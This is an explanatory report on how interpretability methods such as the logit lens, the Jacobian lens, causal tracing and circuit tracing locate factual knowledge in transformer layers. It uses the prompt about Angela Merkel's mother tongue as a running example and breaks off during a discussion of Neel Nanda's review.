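# Combining the logit lens, causal editing and circuit tracing to locate factual knowledge in transformer layers

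## How a transformer recalls a fact

Large language models can state many facts from memory. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model will continue with "German". The fact must somehow come from the model's parameters, the billions of numbers learned in training, and from the calculations the model performs with them on the prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, so researchers have asked which layers hold a given fact and which ones retrieve it. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior.

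Knowing where a model stores a fact could help people update the model when the fact changes, or correct it when it has learned something false. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) altered a single weight matrix so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. The location could also help people remove dangerous knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a method called PISCES that looks for the weights tied to a subject such as biological toxins and edits the subject out of them. Knowing the location would also help someone check what a model knows. According to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a growing body of evidence suggests that models encode substantially more knowledge than they express. But the same paper compared four interpretability methods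 for correcting errors in a safety-critical task and concluded that they could not correct them, although the model's internal representations were nearly perfect.

### One prompt, from tokens to answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the Merkel prompt as its running example. The prompt corresponds to a fact triple of subject, relation and object: (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German). It gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object. Some authors call the subject an "entity" and the object an "attribute".

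Before any layer runs, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose it produces seven tokens here: "The", "mother", "tongue", "of", "Angela", "Merkel", "is". Rarer names break into more pieces ("Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea"). Two positions matter more than the others. "Merkel" is the last subject token, meaning the final token of the subject's name. The model predicts the answer from the vector at "is", the final token of the prompt.

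An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model on which researchers did much of the early work on facts, the vector has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. (GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and is tiny by present standards. Hochman and colleagues used two newer models with about 8 billion each.) From the embedding onward every token position keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$ the update is

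$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell-1}$ is the previous layer's output vector, and $x_i^0$ is the token's embedding. $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each position's vector separately. In the standard design, the MLP works on the sum $x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell}$, so it can use the information attention has just added. Some models, such as GPT-J, run attention and the MLP in parallel instead. The equation omits normalization, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range.

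Because each layer only adds, the vector after the last layer $L$ is a plain sum of everything written at that position:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The final vector can be split into one contribution per component, which makes it easier to locate a fact. But deleting a component does more than subtract its term, because every later layer computed its own term from a residual stream that included it. For example, removing an MLP in layer 5 shifts the outputs of layers 6 to 48, sometimes in ways that compensate for the loss.

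Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position a head scores the current position and all the earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights:

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1}$$

The weight $A_{ij}^{\ell,h}$ determines how much head $h$ reads from position $j$, while the matrix $W_{OV}^{\ell,h}$ determines which information it reads and in what form it writes the result. A head can therefore transform information as well as move it. For example, its matrix could turn a vector that represents a person into one that represents that person's language, in which case the head's parameters would store part of the fact.

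The condition $j \le i$ means that no position receives information from later ones, and much of the research on facts relies on this. The vector at "Angela" cannot depend on "Merkel", so "Merkel" is the first position at which the whole name is available. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes before the name, so the vector at "Merkel" may already carry some trace of it. If the prompt is instead "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", nothing computed at "Merkel" can depend on the question. The layers must then add any information about her language at that position regardless of the question, along with whatever else they store about her.

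At the top of the stack, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at "is" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2). The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_N^{L})\right)$$

where $N$ is the position of the final token. If "German" has the highest probability, the model has recalled the fact. Where the answer is longer than one token, experiments usually score only its first piece, so that "Wash" can stand for "Washington".

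### The MLP as a key-value memory

MLPs make up about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, which is reason enough to look for facts in them. The usual argument for doing so goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* ("feed-forward layer" is another name for the MLP). An MLP is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $f$ between them. Call the rows of the first matrix $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and the rows of the second $v_1, v_2, \dots$. Leaving out constant terms, the output for an input vector $x$ is then

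$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{j} f(x \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

The product $x \cdot k_j$ is large when the input points in the same direction as the key $k_j$. In the original transformer $f$ sets negative products to zero, so a key that does not match contributes nothing. One that does match adds its value vector $v_j$ to the residual stream, in proportion to the strength of the match. The whole thing resembles a lookup table with approximate matching. An MLP is typically four times as wide inside as the residual stream, which for GPT-2 XL gives 6,400 key-value pairs in each layer. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.)

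Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly in the wording, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about meaning. For example, one key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

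The evidence about the values is weaker. The researchers multiplied each value vector by the output embedding matrix to find the next word it favored, then compared that word with the one that followed the example that most strongly activated the matching key. The two words almost never agreed in the lowest ten layers. Above those layers, agreement rose to 3.5 percent, which is thousands of times better than chance but still low. A single memory also didn't usually determine a layer's output. A typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of theirs.

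The experiment gave good evidence that MLPs detect patterns and respond to them, but it did not test fact triples, and it gave little reason to expect one neuron for Merkel's mother tongue. Meng and colleagues applied the idea to facts without assuming such a neuron. They treated the MLP's second matrix as a linear associative memory, in which one matrix $W$ stores many key-value pairs by approximately satisfying $Wk = v$ for each. The key for a subject is then a pattern of activity across all the neurons in the layer, and the pairs share the same weights.

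Researchers still use the key-value reading. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the memories with features extracted by a separately trained network. Newer designs complicate this reading somewhat. In Llama 3's gated MLPs, a second projection of the input also scales each coefficient. DeepSeek-V3 divides its MLPs into many "experts", only some of which process each token.

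### The three-stage account

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the most widely used description of factual recall, which has three stages. First, MLPs in the early layers add the subject's attributes to the vector at the last subject token, a process called enrichment. At "Merkel", these attributes might include German, chancellor, Berlin and physicist. Second, information about the relation, "mother tongue", reaches the final token, "is". Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched vector at "Merkel" and write it at "is", where the unembedding turns it into "German".

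The account has experimental support, mostly from interventions that block or restore parts of the computation, but it is best treated as a testable hypothesis. If it holds, disabling early MLPs at "Merkel" should damage the answer much more than disabling them at "of". Cutting the final token's attention to "Merkel" should do the most damage in the upper layers, where extraction is supposed to happen, and "German" should be hard to find in the vector at "is" before those layers.

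Researchers who accept the broad outline disagree about where the fact is stored. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall the subject's properties and that attention merely copies the result to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues put more weight on the early MLPs, and they also found attention heads whose own matrices map subjects to attributes. If they are right, a search confined to MLPs would miss part of the storage. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which would complicate attempts to locate facts by layer. The layer that stores Merkel's mother tongue in one model may then be an accident of training, and there would be no reason to expect the same layer in another model.

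Some of the answer may come from the relation words rather than the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified "relation heads", which attend from the final token to the relation words and promote many attributes of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. In the Merkel prompt, such a head would raise the scores of German, French and English. "German" could then score highest because two separate effects add together, one promoting languages and the other promoting things connected with Merkel. That would also explain why wrong answers of the right type often rank just below the correct one.

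Hochman and colleagues point out that "retrieval" could mean either a gradual build-up over a range of layers or a definite point at which the vector contains enough information to yield the answer. Reporting that a model retrieves a fact "at layer 15" assumes the second meaning. "Located" is also ambiguous, since a layer can store a fact, move it or only display it.

### Three families of method and the case for combining them

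Three kinds of methods provide evidence about where a transformer stores a fact. The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to an intermediate vector to see which tokens it favors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which first converts the vector to the coordinates of the final layer. Causal tracing and editing change either a vector during one run or the model's weights, and measure the effect on the answer. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the MLPs with a trained, more interpretable substitute and draws a graph of which parts influenced which others on a single prompt.

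Each method can mislead. The logit lens may decode "German" from a vector even if no later layer uses that information. Intervening on a layer that matters may have no effect because other layers compensate. A circuit graph describes a substitute model, which may reach the same answer as the original by a different mechanism.

This is the usual argument for triangulation, which means testing one claim with methods that would fail for different reasons. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) defined it more strictly for research into the causes of disease, requiring at least two approaches to the same causal question with different and largely unrelated sources of bias. They also asked researchers to name each bias and, where possible, say which way it would push the result. Agreement is most persuasive when the biases would have pushed the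 results in opposite directions. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should choose the approaches in advance, so that they complement one another.

The number of methods matters much less than whether they share a weakness. Lawlor and colleagues describe several statistical techniques that all adjust for the same measured variables in the same dataset. If an important variable is missing, every technique will be wrong in much the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens also share weaknesses. Both decode vectors with the same unembedding matrix, and neither shows whether the model uses the decoded information, so their agreement about a layer is closer to the result of one test than two.

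## Stating the location claim and choosing the facts

Any of these methods can give a researcher a layer number for almost any prompt, so the first step is to write down a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. "Layer 17 holds Merkel's mother tongue" is too vague. It could mean that the layer's weights store the fact, that the model has finished processing her name by that layer, that attention moves the answer there, or that "German" can be read there. A result that refutes one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. The literature often uses one word for all of them. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists both methods that translate vectors into words and methods that intervene on the model under "localizing".

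### Four meanings of "located"

The claim about storage is the strongest of the four and the hardest to test. Meng and colleagues placed storage in middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, and the component, the layers and the token could each be wrong. The most direct test is to edit the weights. An edit to the named layer counts against the claim if it leaves "German" in place, changes it only for the exact wording used in the edit, or also changes the mother tongue of other German speakers. It also counts against the claim if the edit works equally well in a distant layer.

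Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, set three criteria for the components that support a fact: removing them should stop the model from giving the answer, restoring their activity should recover the answer when placeholders have replaced the subject, and neither step should affect other facts. They found different components for different question formats, so a claim about where a fact is stored should also specify the question format. Restoring activity alone is weaker evidence, because a restored layer may only pass on what an earlier layer retrieved. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restored parts of a corrupted run and warned that the effects they measured do not identify where knowledge is stored.

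A second claim is that the model has finished processing the subject by some layer. Hochman and colleagues test this with an operation called "lock", which copies the subject's vectors after a given layer into every later layer, so that later layers can't add anything to them. They then look for the earliest layer at which the model can be locked and still give the right answer. This is layer 9 in their illustration with the Merkel prompt. Over 2,000 facts per model, the average was 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36, though some facts took until layer 15 or even 20. The claim is false if locking at the claimed layer changes the answer. Even if the answer stays the same, that layer may store nothing about Merkel, since it could be the last of several that the model needs.

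The transfer claim is that attention in a given range of layers carries the answer from the subject to the final token. It can be tested by blocking that attention, and it fails if this does no more damage than blocking attention in other layers. In a 2023 paper, Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject in GPT-2 XL, nine layers at a time. Blocking it in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. But a large drop shows only that attention carried something important in those layers. It could have carried "Merkel", which later layers turned into "German". To check for this, Geva and colleagues also decoded what attention wrote at the final token. In 68.2 percent of prompts, the top token in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer.

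The logit lens tests the last claim, that the answer is readable at a layer. That claim fails if "German" does not rank near the top at the named layer and token. Readability is a poor guide to the other three claims. Geva and colleagues found that, in the cases where attention extracted the answer, its average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000th. The model could evidently get the answer from that vector, but someone using the logit lens would probably have missed it.

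A location claim can be misread if it doesn't state how the layers are numbered and whether it concerns one fact or an average. Meng and colleagues count layers from 0, so their layer 17 is the eighteenth. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the effects they measured peaked at the last subject token, but individual facts departed from this. When GPT-2 XL recalled that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the token "Mitsubishi" was decisive and "Electric" hardly mattered. An average can suggest where to look for the fact about Merkel's mother tongue, but it can't establish that fact's location.

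### CounterFact

Most experiments in this field take their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test edits. It has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects. Each record contains a subject, a relation, the true object, a false object of the same kind, and a prompt that stops just before the object. It also includes two paraphrases of the prompt and up to ten "neighborhood" prompts about other subjects that share the true object. If the fact is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a neighborhood prompt might be about the location of the Louvre. Researchers use the paraphrases to test whether an edit carries over to other wordings, and the neighborhood prompts to check that it hasn't changed facts about other subjects.

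For causal tracing, Meng and colleagues needed facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. They let the model continue CounterFact prompts, kept the cases in which it named the correct object before any other capitalized word, and used the text up to that object as the new prompt. The model knew some of these facts only weakly, and on average it gave the correct token a probability of only 27.0 percent. Some prompts were also odd because the model had written part of the text. One is an unfinished sentence about the field a medical association's expertise is *not* in, but "medicine" is counted as the correct answer.

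### Recall, heuristics and guesses

A model can answer correctly without recalling a fact, by inferring the answer from the sound of a name or the wording of the prompt. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, a set that several well-known studies had used. They found that 510 of the answers might rely on heuristics: 335 on the prompt's wording, 155 on a person's name and 20 on both. About 365 prompts were about subjects probably too obscure for the model to have memorized. That left roughly 478 that might be real recall, though some of those could be lucky guesses, because CounterFact had too few paraphrases per fact for their test of guessing.

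They then built separate sets of prompts for each way of answering. For exact recall, they required a correct answer about a subject with more than 1,000 page views on Wikipedia. The answer had to be among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, and none of their filters for heuristics could flag it. For heuristics, they invented names, so that the model could not have learned anything about the subjects. Guesses were answers about obscure subjects that reached the top three for only one paraphrase. Ordinary text that called for no fact served as a comparison. (The guesses did not have to be correct, and for an invented person there is no correct answer.)

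Causal tracing gave a different picture for each group. Only exact recall had the well-known peak at the middle-layer MLPs on the last subject token. For guesses and ordinary text, the late layers at the final token mattered most, and for heuristics no position stood out. Blocking attention in GPT-2 XL also separated the groups:

| Group | Example of a completion | Largest drop in probability, subject blocked | Largest drop, other tokens blocked |
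|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore* | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guess | Sonar Kollektiv originated in *Russia* | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of *Japan* | little or none | 20% |
| Ordinary text | Nara also enjoyed success in *the* | 7% | 50% |

A small classifier using only the tracing results identified the correct group out of four 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

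Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixed set of 1,000 prompts, only 330 of which were exact recall, and the average still had roughly the familiar peak. A researcher who saw only that average would conclude that middle-layer MLPs retrieve the answer, even though two-thirds of the prompts would not support this if traced separately.

I would not treat the groups as perfectly clean, though.

The recall prompts differ from the others in the model's confidence as well as in type, and when Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability prompts, the final token mattered more. Their 1,322 recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts. The study is also limited to prompts that begin with the subject, and the Merkel prompt does not begin that way.

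### Rules for choosing prompts

The model must already answer correctly, because every later test measures the loss or recovery of that answer. Some studies use a looser standard. Lu and colleagues worked with the difference between the logits of the true object and a false one, or "foil":

$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(\text{true object}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{foil})$$

They required a difference of at least 1, which makes the true object about 2.7 times as probable as the foil, and required that adding noise to the subject reduce the difference by at least 0.5. A model can meet both conditions and still rank a third word first. Their example, "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", has another problem, since the answer is in the subject's name. The noise requirement is still worth copying, because Saynova and colleagues found 22 CounterFact prompts for which corrupting the subject made the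 original answer *more* likely, which suggests that the rest of the prompt revealed the answer.

Filters like these also narrow what the result applies to. To find 256 usable records, Lu and colleagues had to go through 390 for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral. The two models were therefore tested on different sets of facts, which could partly explain a difference between their layers.

The answer should be a single token, because otherwise the experimenter locates only a fragment of it. For example, when asked where the band Don Broco started, Llama 2 7B produces "Bed", which could be the start of "Bedford" or of an ordinary English word. However, this rule favors common answers, such as large countries and major languages, which are also the easiest to guess.

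Each prompt needs a matched counterfactual. For the Merkel prompt, Hochman and colleagues use "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". The two subjects are of the same type and occupy the same token positions. Activation patching copies a vector from one run into the same position in another, so if one name were a token longer, the vector for "Merkel" could end up on the wrong word. The rest of the prompt is identical, so any difference between the runs must come from the name. The answers must also differ, or the experimenter couldn't tell which subject determined the model's output. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, so a pair that matches in one model may not match in another.

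Finally, the researcher must keep some prompts out of the search. Someone who tries 48 layers and reports the best one will overstate its effect, because part of its lead is luck. Lu and colleagues chose a layer using 128 prompts and then tested it on 128 others. In Qwen3, layer 44 came first both times. In Mixtral, they had chosen layer 19, but layer 21 did slightly better on the new prompts (0.496 against 0.457), so they claimed only a broad band of middle layers. For a claim about a single fact, the researcher can hold back some wordings of that fact instead. Elhelo and colleagues used five paraphrases to find components and two to test them, and they also split the other facts they used to check for side effects. When a dataset is split by fact, all the paraphrases of a fact should go on the same side, or the test set will contain facts already used in the search.

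### The four claims for Angela Merkel

The Merkel prompt needs screening first, because her name sounds German. A researcher could replace her name with invented German names and see whether the model still answers "German". If it does, the name alone may be enough to produce the answer, and a better test would use someone whose name suggests the wrong language, such as Joseph Conrad, whose mother tongue was Polish. Bill Gates is also an imperfect counterfactual, since "English" may be the model's default when it knows nothing about the subject. Adding a French speaker as a second counterfactual would help.

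Suppose GPT-2 XL passes this screening. The layers in the table, numbered from 0, come from averages reported by Meng and colleagues, who found that the effect of the MLPs was centered on layer 17 at the last subject token and that of attention on layer 32 at the final token. The exact ranges and thresholds are illustrative, and a researcher would have to set them before seeing any results.

| Claim | Prediction | What would count against it |
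|---|---|---|
| MLP weights in layers 13–22 store the fact. | Editing them to "French" with one wording also changes the answer for held-back wordings, and other German speakers keep "German". | The edit works only for the original wording, changes other people's languages, or works equally well in layers 33–42. |
| Processing of "Angela Merkel" is complete by layer 23. | Locking both name tokens after layer 23 leaves "German" as the top answer. | Another answer comes first. |
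| Attention carries "German" to "is" in layers 28–36. | Blocking attention from "is" to the name in these layers at least halves the probability of "German", and what attention writes there decodes to "German". | Blocking layers 5–13 does as much damage, or the output decodes to something else. |
| "German" is readable at "is" from layer 37. | The logit lens ranks "German" first from layer 37 onward, and "English" first in the Gates prompt. | "German" takes the lead only later, or also leads in the Gates prompt. |

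All four claims could be true together, even though they name different layers. For example, an edit could work at layer 17 while the logit lens first shows "German" at layer 37. Other combinations would be suspicious. Once the last layer that reads from "Merkel" has run, locking the vectors at that position cannot affect the answer, because nothing uses them any more. If locking them at layer 40 still changed the answer, attention must be reading from that position after layer 40, and the claim that the transfer happens in layers 28–36 would be at best incomplete. If "German" were the top prediction at "is" by layer 10, well before the supposed transfer, the most likely explanations would be an earlier transfer or a prompt that gives the answer away.

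## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Of the four claims about Angela Merkel, the one about readability is the easiest to test. The researcher runs the model once on the prompt, takes the vector at "is" after some layer, and decodes it as if it were the last one. This is the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_i^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_i^{\ell})\right)$$

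At the top layer, where $\ell = L$, the formula gives the model's actual prediction. At a lower layer, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Nobody trained this shortened model to predict anything, so its predictions might not have made sense.

### Reading GPT-2 layer by layer

The logit lens comes from a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which ran GPT-2 XL on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at each position for every second layer. The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense, higher layers tended to give a word of the right kind, and layers above those gave better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, some layers gave "oreceptor", which would have made "autoreceptor", before later layers gave "oregressive" for "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the top token in some layers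 was "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma and the correct word was "billion". An intermediate layer's top token can therefore differ from both the model's final prediction and the correct token.

Looking only at the top token leaves out much of the information at each layer, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the token that eventually came first. It was usually near the top by the middle layers. One exception was a prompt that included the phrase "when people say plasma" and later ended with "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but at the final token the word ranked low until the last few layers. At the first "plasma", however, the word ranked very high in the intermediate layers, so the information was present in the model but at a different position from the one where the prediction was made.

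For the Merkel prompt, the researcher would record the ranks of "German" and "English" at the token "is" after each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. The layer at which "German" becomes readable depends on the rank threshold chosen, because a token can enter the top ten many layers before it ranks first.

### Why the lower layers are hard to read

The logit lens can detect "German" in a layer only if the layer represents it in the same direction that the unembedding uses. According to nostalgebraist, this is likely because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and because training usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. But neither property forces the layers to share coordinates. A model could carry out the same computation with its vectors rotated at every layer, and the logit lens would then produce gibberish.

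Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers. An early MLP writes "German" as $(0, 1)$, a later layer turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, and the unembedding computes the score for "German" from the first number. After the early MLP, the logit lens gives "German" a score of zero, although the model has already looked up the answer.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, worked out what the method leaves out. They considered a small change to the vector after layer $\ell$ and asked how it would alter the final vector. To a first approximation, the answer is the original change multiplied by

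$$\prod_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(I + J_M^{k}\right)\left(I + J_A^{k}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ are matrices of derivatives that describe how the attention and the MLP in layer $k$ respond to small changes in their input. If only one layer remains, the product expands to $I + J_A + J_M + J_M J_A$. The first term is the part of the change that travels up the residual stream unchanged, and the others are the parts that pass through attention, through the MLP, or through both in turn. The logit lens keeps only $I$, even with ten layers remaining, when the expansion has $2^{20}$ terms, or about a million. Many of the omitted terms may be tiny, but leaving them out helps explain why the readings get worse in earlier layers.

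Readouts are also harder to interpret at the last subject token, because the unembedding scores candidates for the *next* token, and "Merkel" is followed by "is". Even if the vector at "Merkel" holds her language in a form that later layers can use, there is no particular reason to expect "German" to rank highly there. This may be why the answers that Geva and colleagues looked for ranked so low in the subject's vector.

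### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens, which dates from 2023, corrects for the change in coordinates with a trained adjustment. Each layer gets its own matrix $A_\ell$ and constant vector $b_\ell$, and training makes the decoded result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(x_i^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell\, x_i^{\ell} + b_\ell)\right)$$

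This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output, but locating a fact requires knowing what the vector contains now. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested the tuned lens on a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying the planet Mars. It gave "red" from 38 percent of the way up Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never ranked "Mars" first. It had apparently learned to infer the likely answer from clues in the vector. In roughly the lowest third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt.

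Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, measures what happens to the final vectors when an intermediate one changes slightly. In this report's notation:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, i,\, j \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{\ell}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(x_i^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, x_i^{\ell})\right)$$

The expression in square brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row $r$ and column $s$ is the rate at which the $r$-th number of the final vector changes as the $s$-th number of the intermediate vector increases. In GPT-2 XL the matrix would be 1,600 by 1,600. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

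The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, which Gurnee and colleagues took over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. On a single prompt, the derivative mixes a vector's general effect on the model's output with its effect in that context. For example, if the prompt asks for the capital of the country where Merkel's language is mainly spoken, strengthening the "German" direction might mostly raise the score of "Berlin". Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts should largely cancel these context-specific effects, leaving the direction's general tendency to make the model output "German".

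They also averaged over positions. For each position $i$, they measured the effect on the final vector at $i$ itself and at every later position $j$. This matters most at the last subject token, where the model may be holding "German" for use several words later. It also seems to account for most of the measured improvement over the logit lens. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, noted that versions restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. The cost of averaging is that one fixed matrix replaces a derivative that differs from prompt to prompt. (Reliance on derivatives is also an assumption that the Jacobian lens shares with some circuit-tracing methods.)

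To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that each required an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept best in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and much larger for arithmetic and for prompts in other languages. On the Mars prompt, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but in layers before 58 percent of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

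| Lens | What it does to the vector before decoding | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Misses information that later layers have yet to convert |
| Tuned lens | Applies a matrix and a constant trained to match the final prediction | Shows the likely answer before the model has worked it out |
| Jacobian lens | Applies the average derivative of the current and later final vectors | Gives mostly noise in the lowest third of the layers |

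The Jacobian lens is noisy in the lower layers, which seriously limits its use for studying factual recall. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the averaged derivative misses it. In Hochman and colleagues' lock experiments, models had typically finished processing the subject well within the lowest third of their layers. Those were different models, but if the pattern is similar, the Jacobian lens is least reliable in the layers where enrichment is supposed to happen.

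All three lenses also rank single tokens, which is awkward for names and long words. For a prompt that depended on the concept of photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens's closest match was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a "template lens". They averaged the model's vectors over many passages that stopped just before a given word, applied some statistical correction, and used the result as that word's direction. When they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the Jacobian-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not work. However, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

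### Swapping one concept for another

If "spider" appears under the lens while a model works out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model may be using that concept or the concept may be a by-product. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing it. At each layer, every token has a lens vector, which is its row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. They put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculated how much of each was present in the model's vector $x$:

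$$c = V^{+}x, \qquad x' = x + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which extracts the two amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If $c$ is $(5, 1)$, then $x$ loses four units of the "spider" vector and gains four units of the "ant" vector. The part of $x$ orthogonal to both vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

They repeated this with 50 two-step factual prompts, each time replacing the original concept with a random one from the same category. The correct answer for the new concept ranked first in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

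The "spider" vector might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would just replace one answer with another. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before working out the answer.

They also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the same concept. Lens vectors explained only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance in these averages. But swapping just that part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest did so in 28 percent. When they prevented the rest from affecting the lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell from 28 to 6 percent.

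This is good evidence that the Claude models identify the animal before they retrieve the number of legs, but it is much weaker evidence of where either fact is stored. The researchers made each swap at every token position and across a range of layers, so a successful swap does not tie the concept to one place. It does suggest that the model retrieved the ant's six legs after at least some of the swapped layers had run, but many weights after that point could have done the retrieval.

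The Merkel prompt needs only one step, and one-step facts may not depend on these directions the way two-step prompts do. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step prompts fell to nearly zero. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. Finding out whether the "German" direction matters for Merkel would require testing it on that prompt.

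### Nanda's review and the replications

Anthropic asked Nanda to review the paper publicly, and Nanda was convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the Jacobian lens gives approximate access to it. Nanda used the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why the lens might work. At "Jordan", enrichment adds basketball, Chicago and other facts about him. Many later computations might use "basketball", so representing it in a consistent direction would be efficient for the model. Some of those computations end with the model outputting the word.

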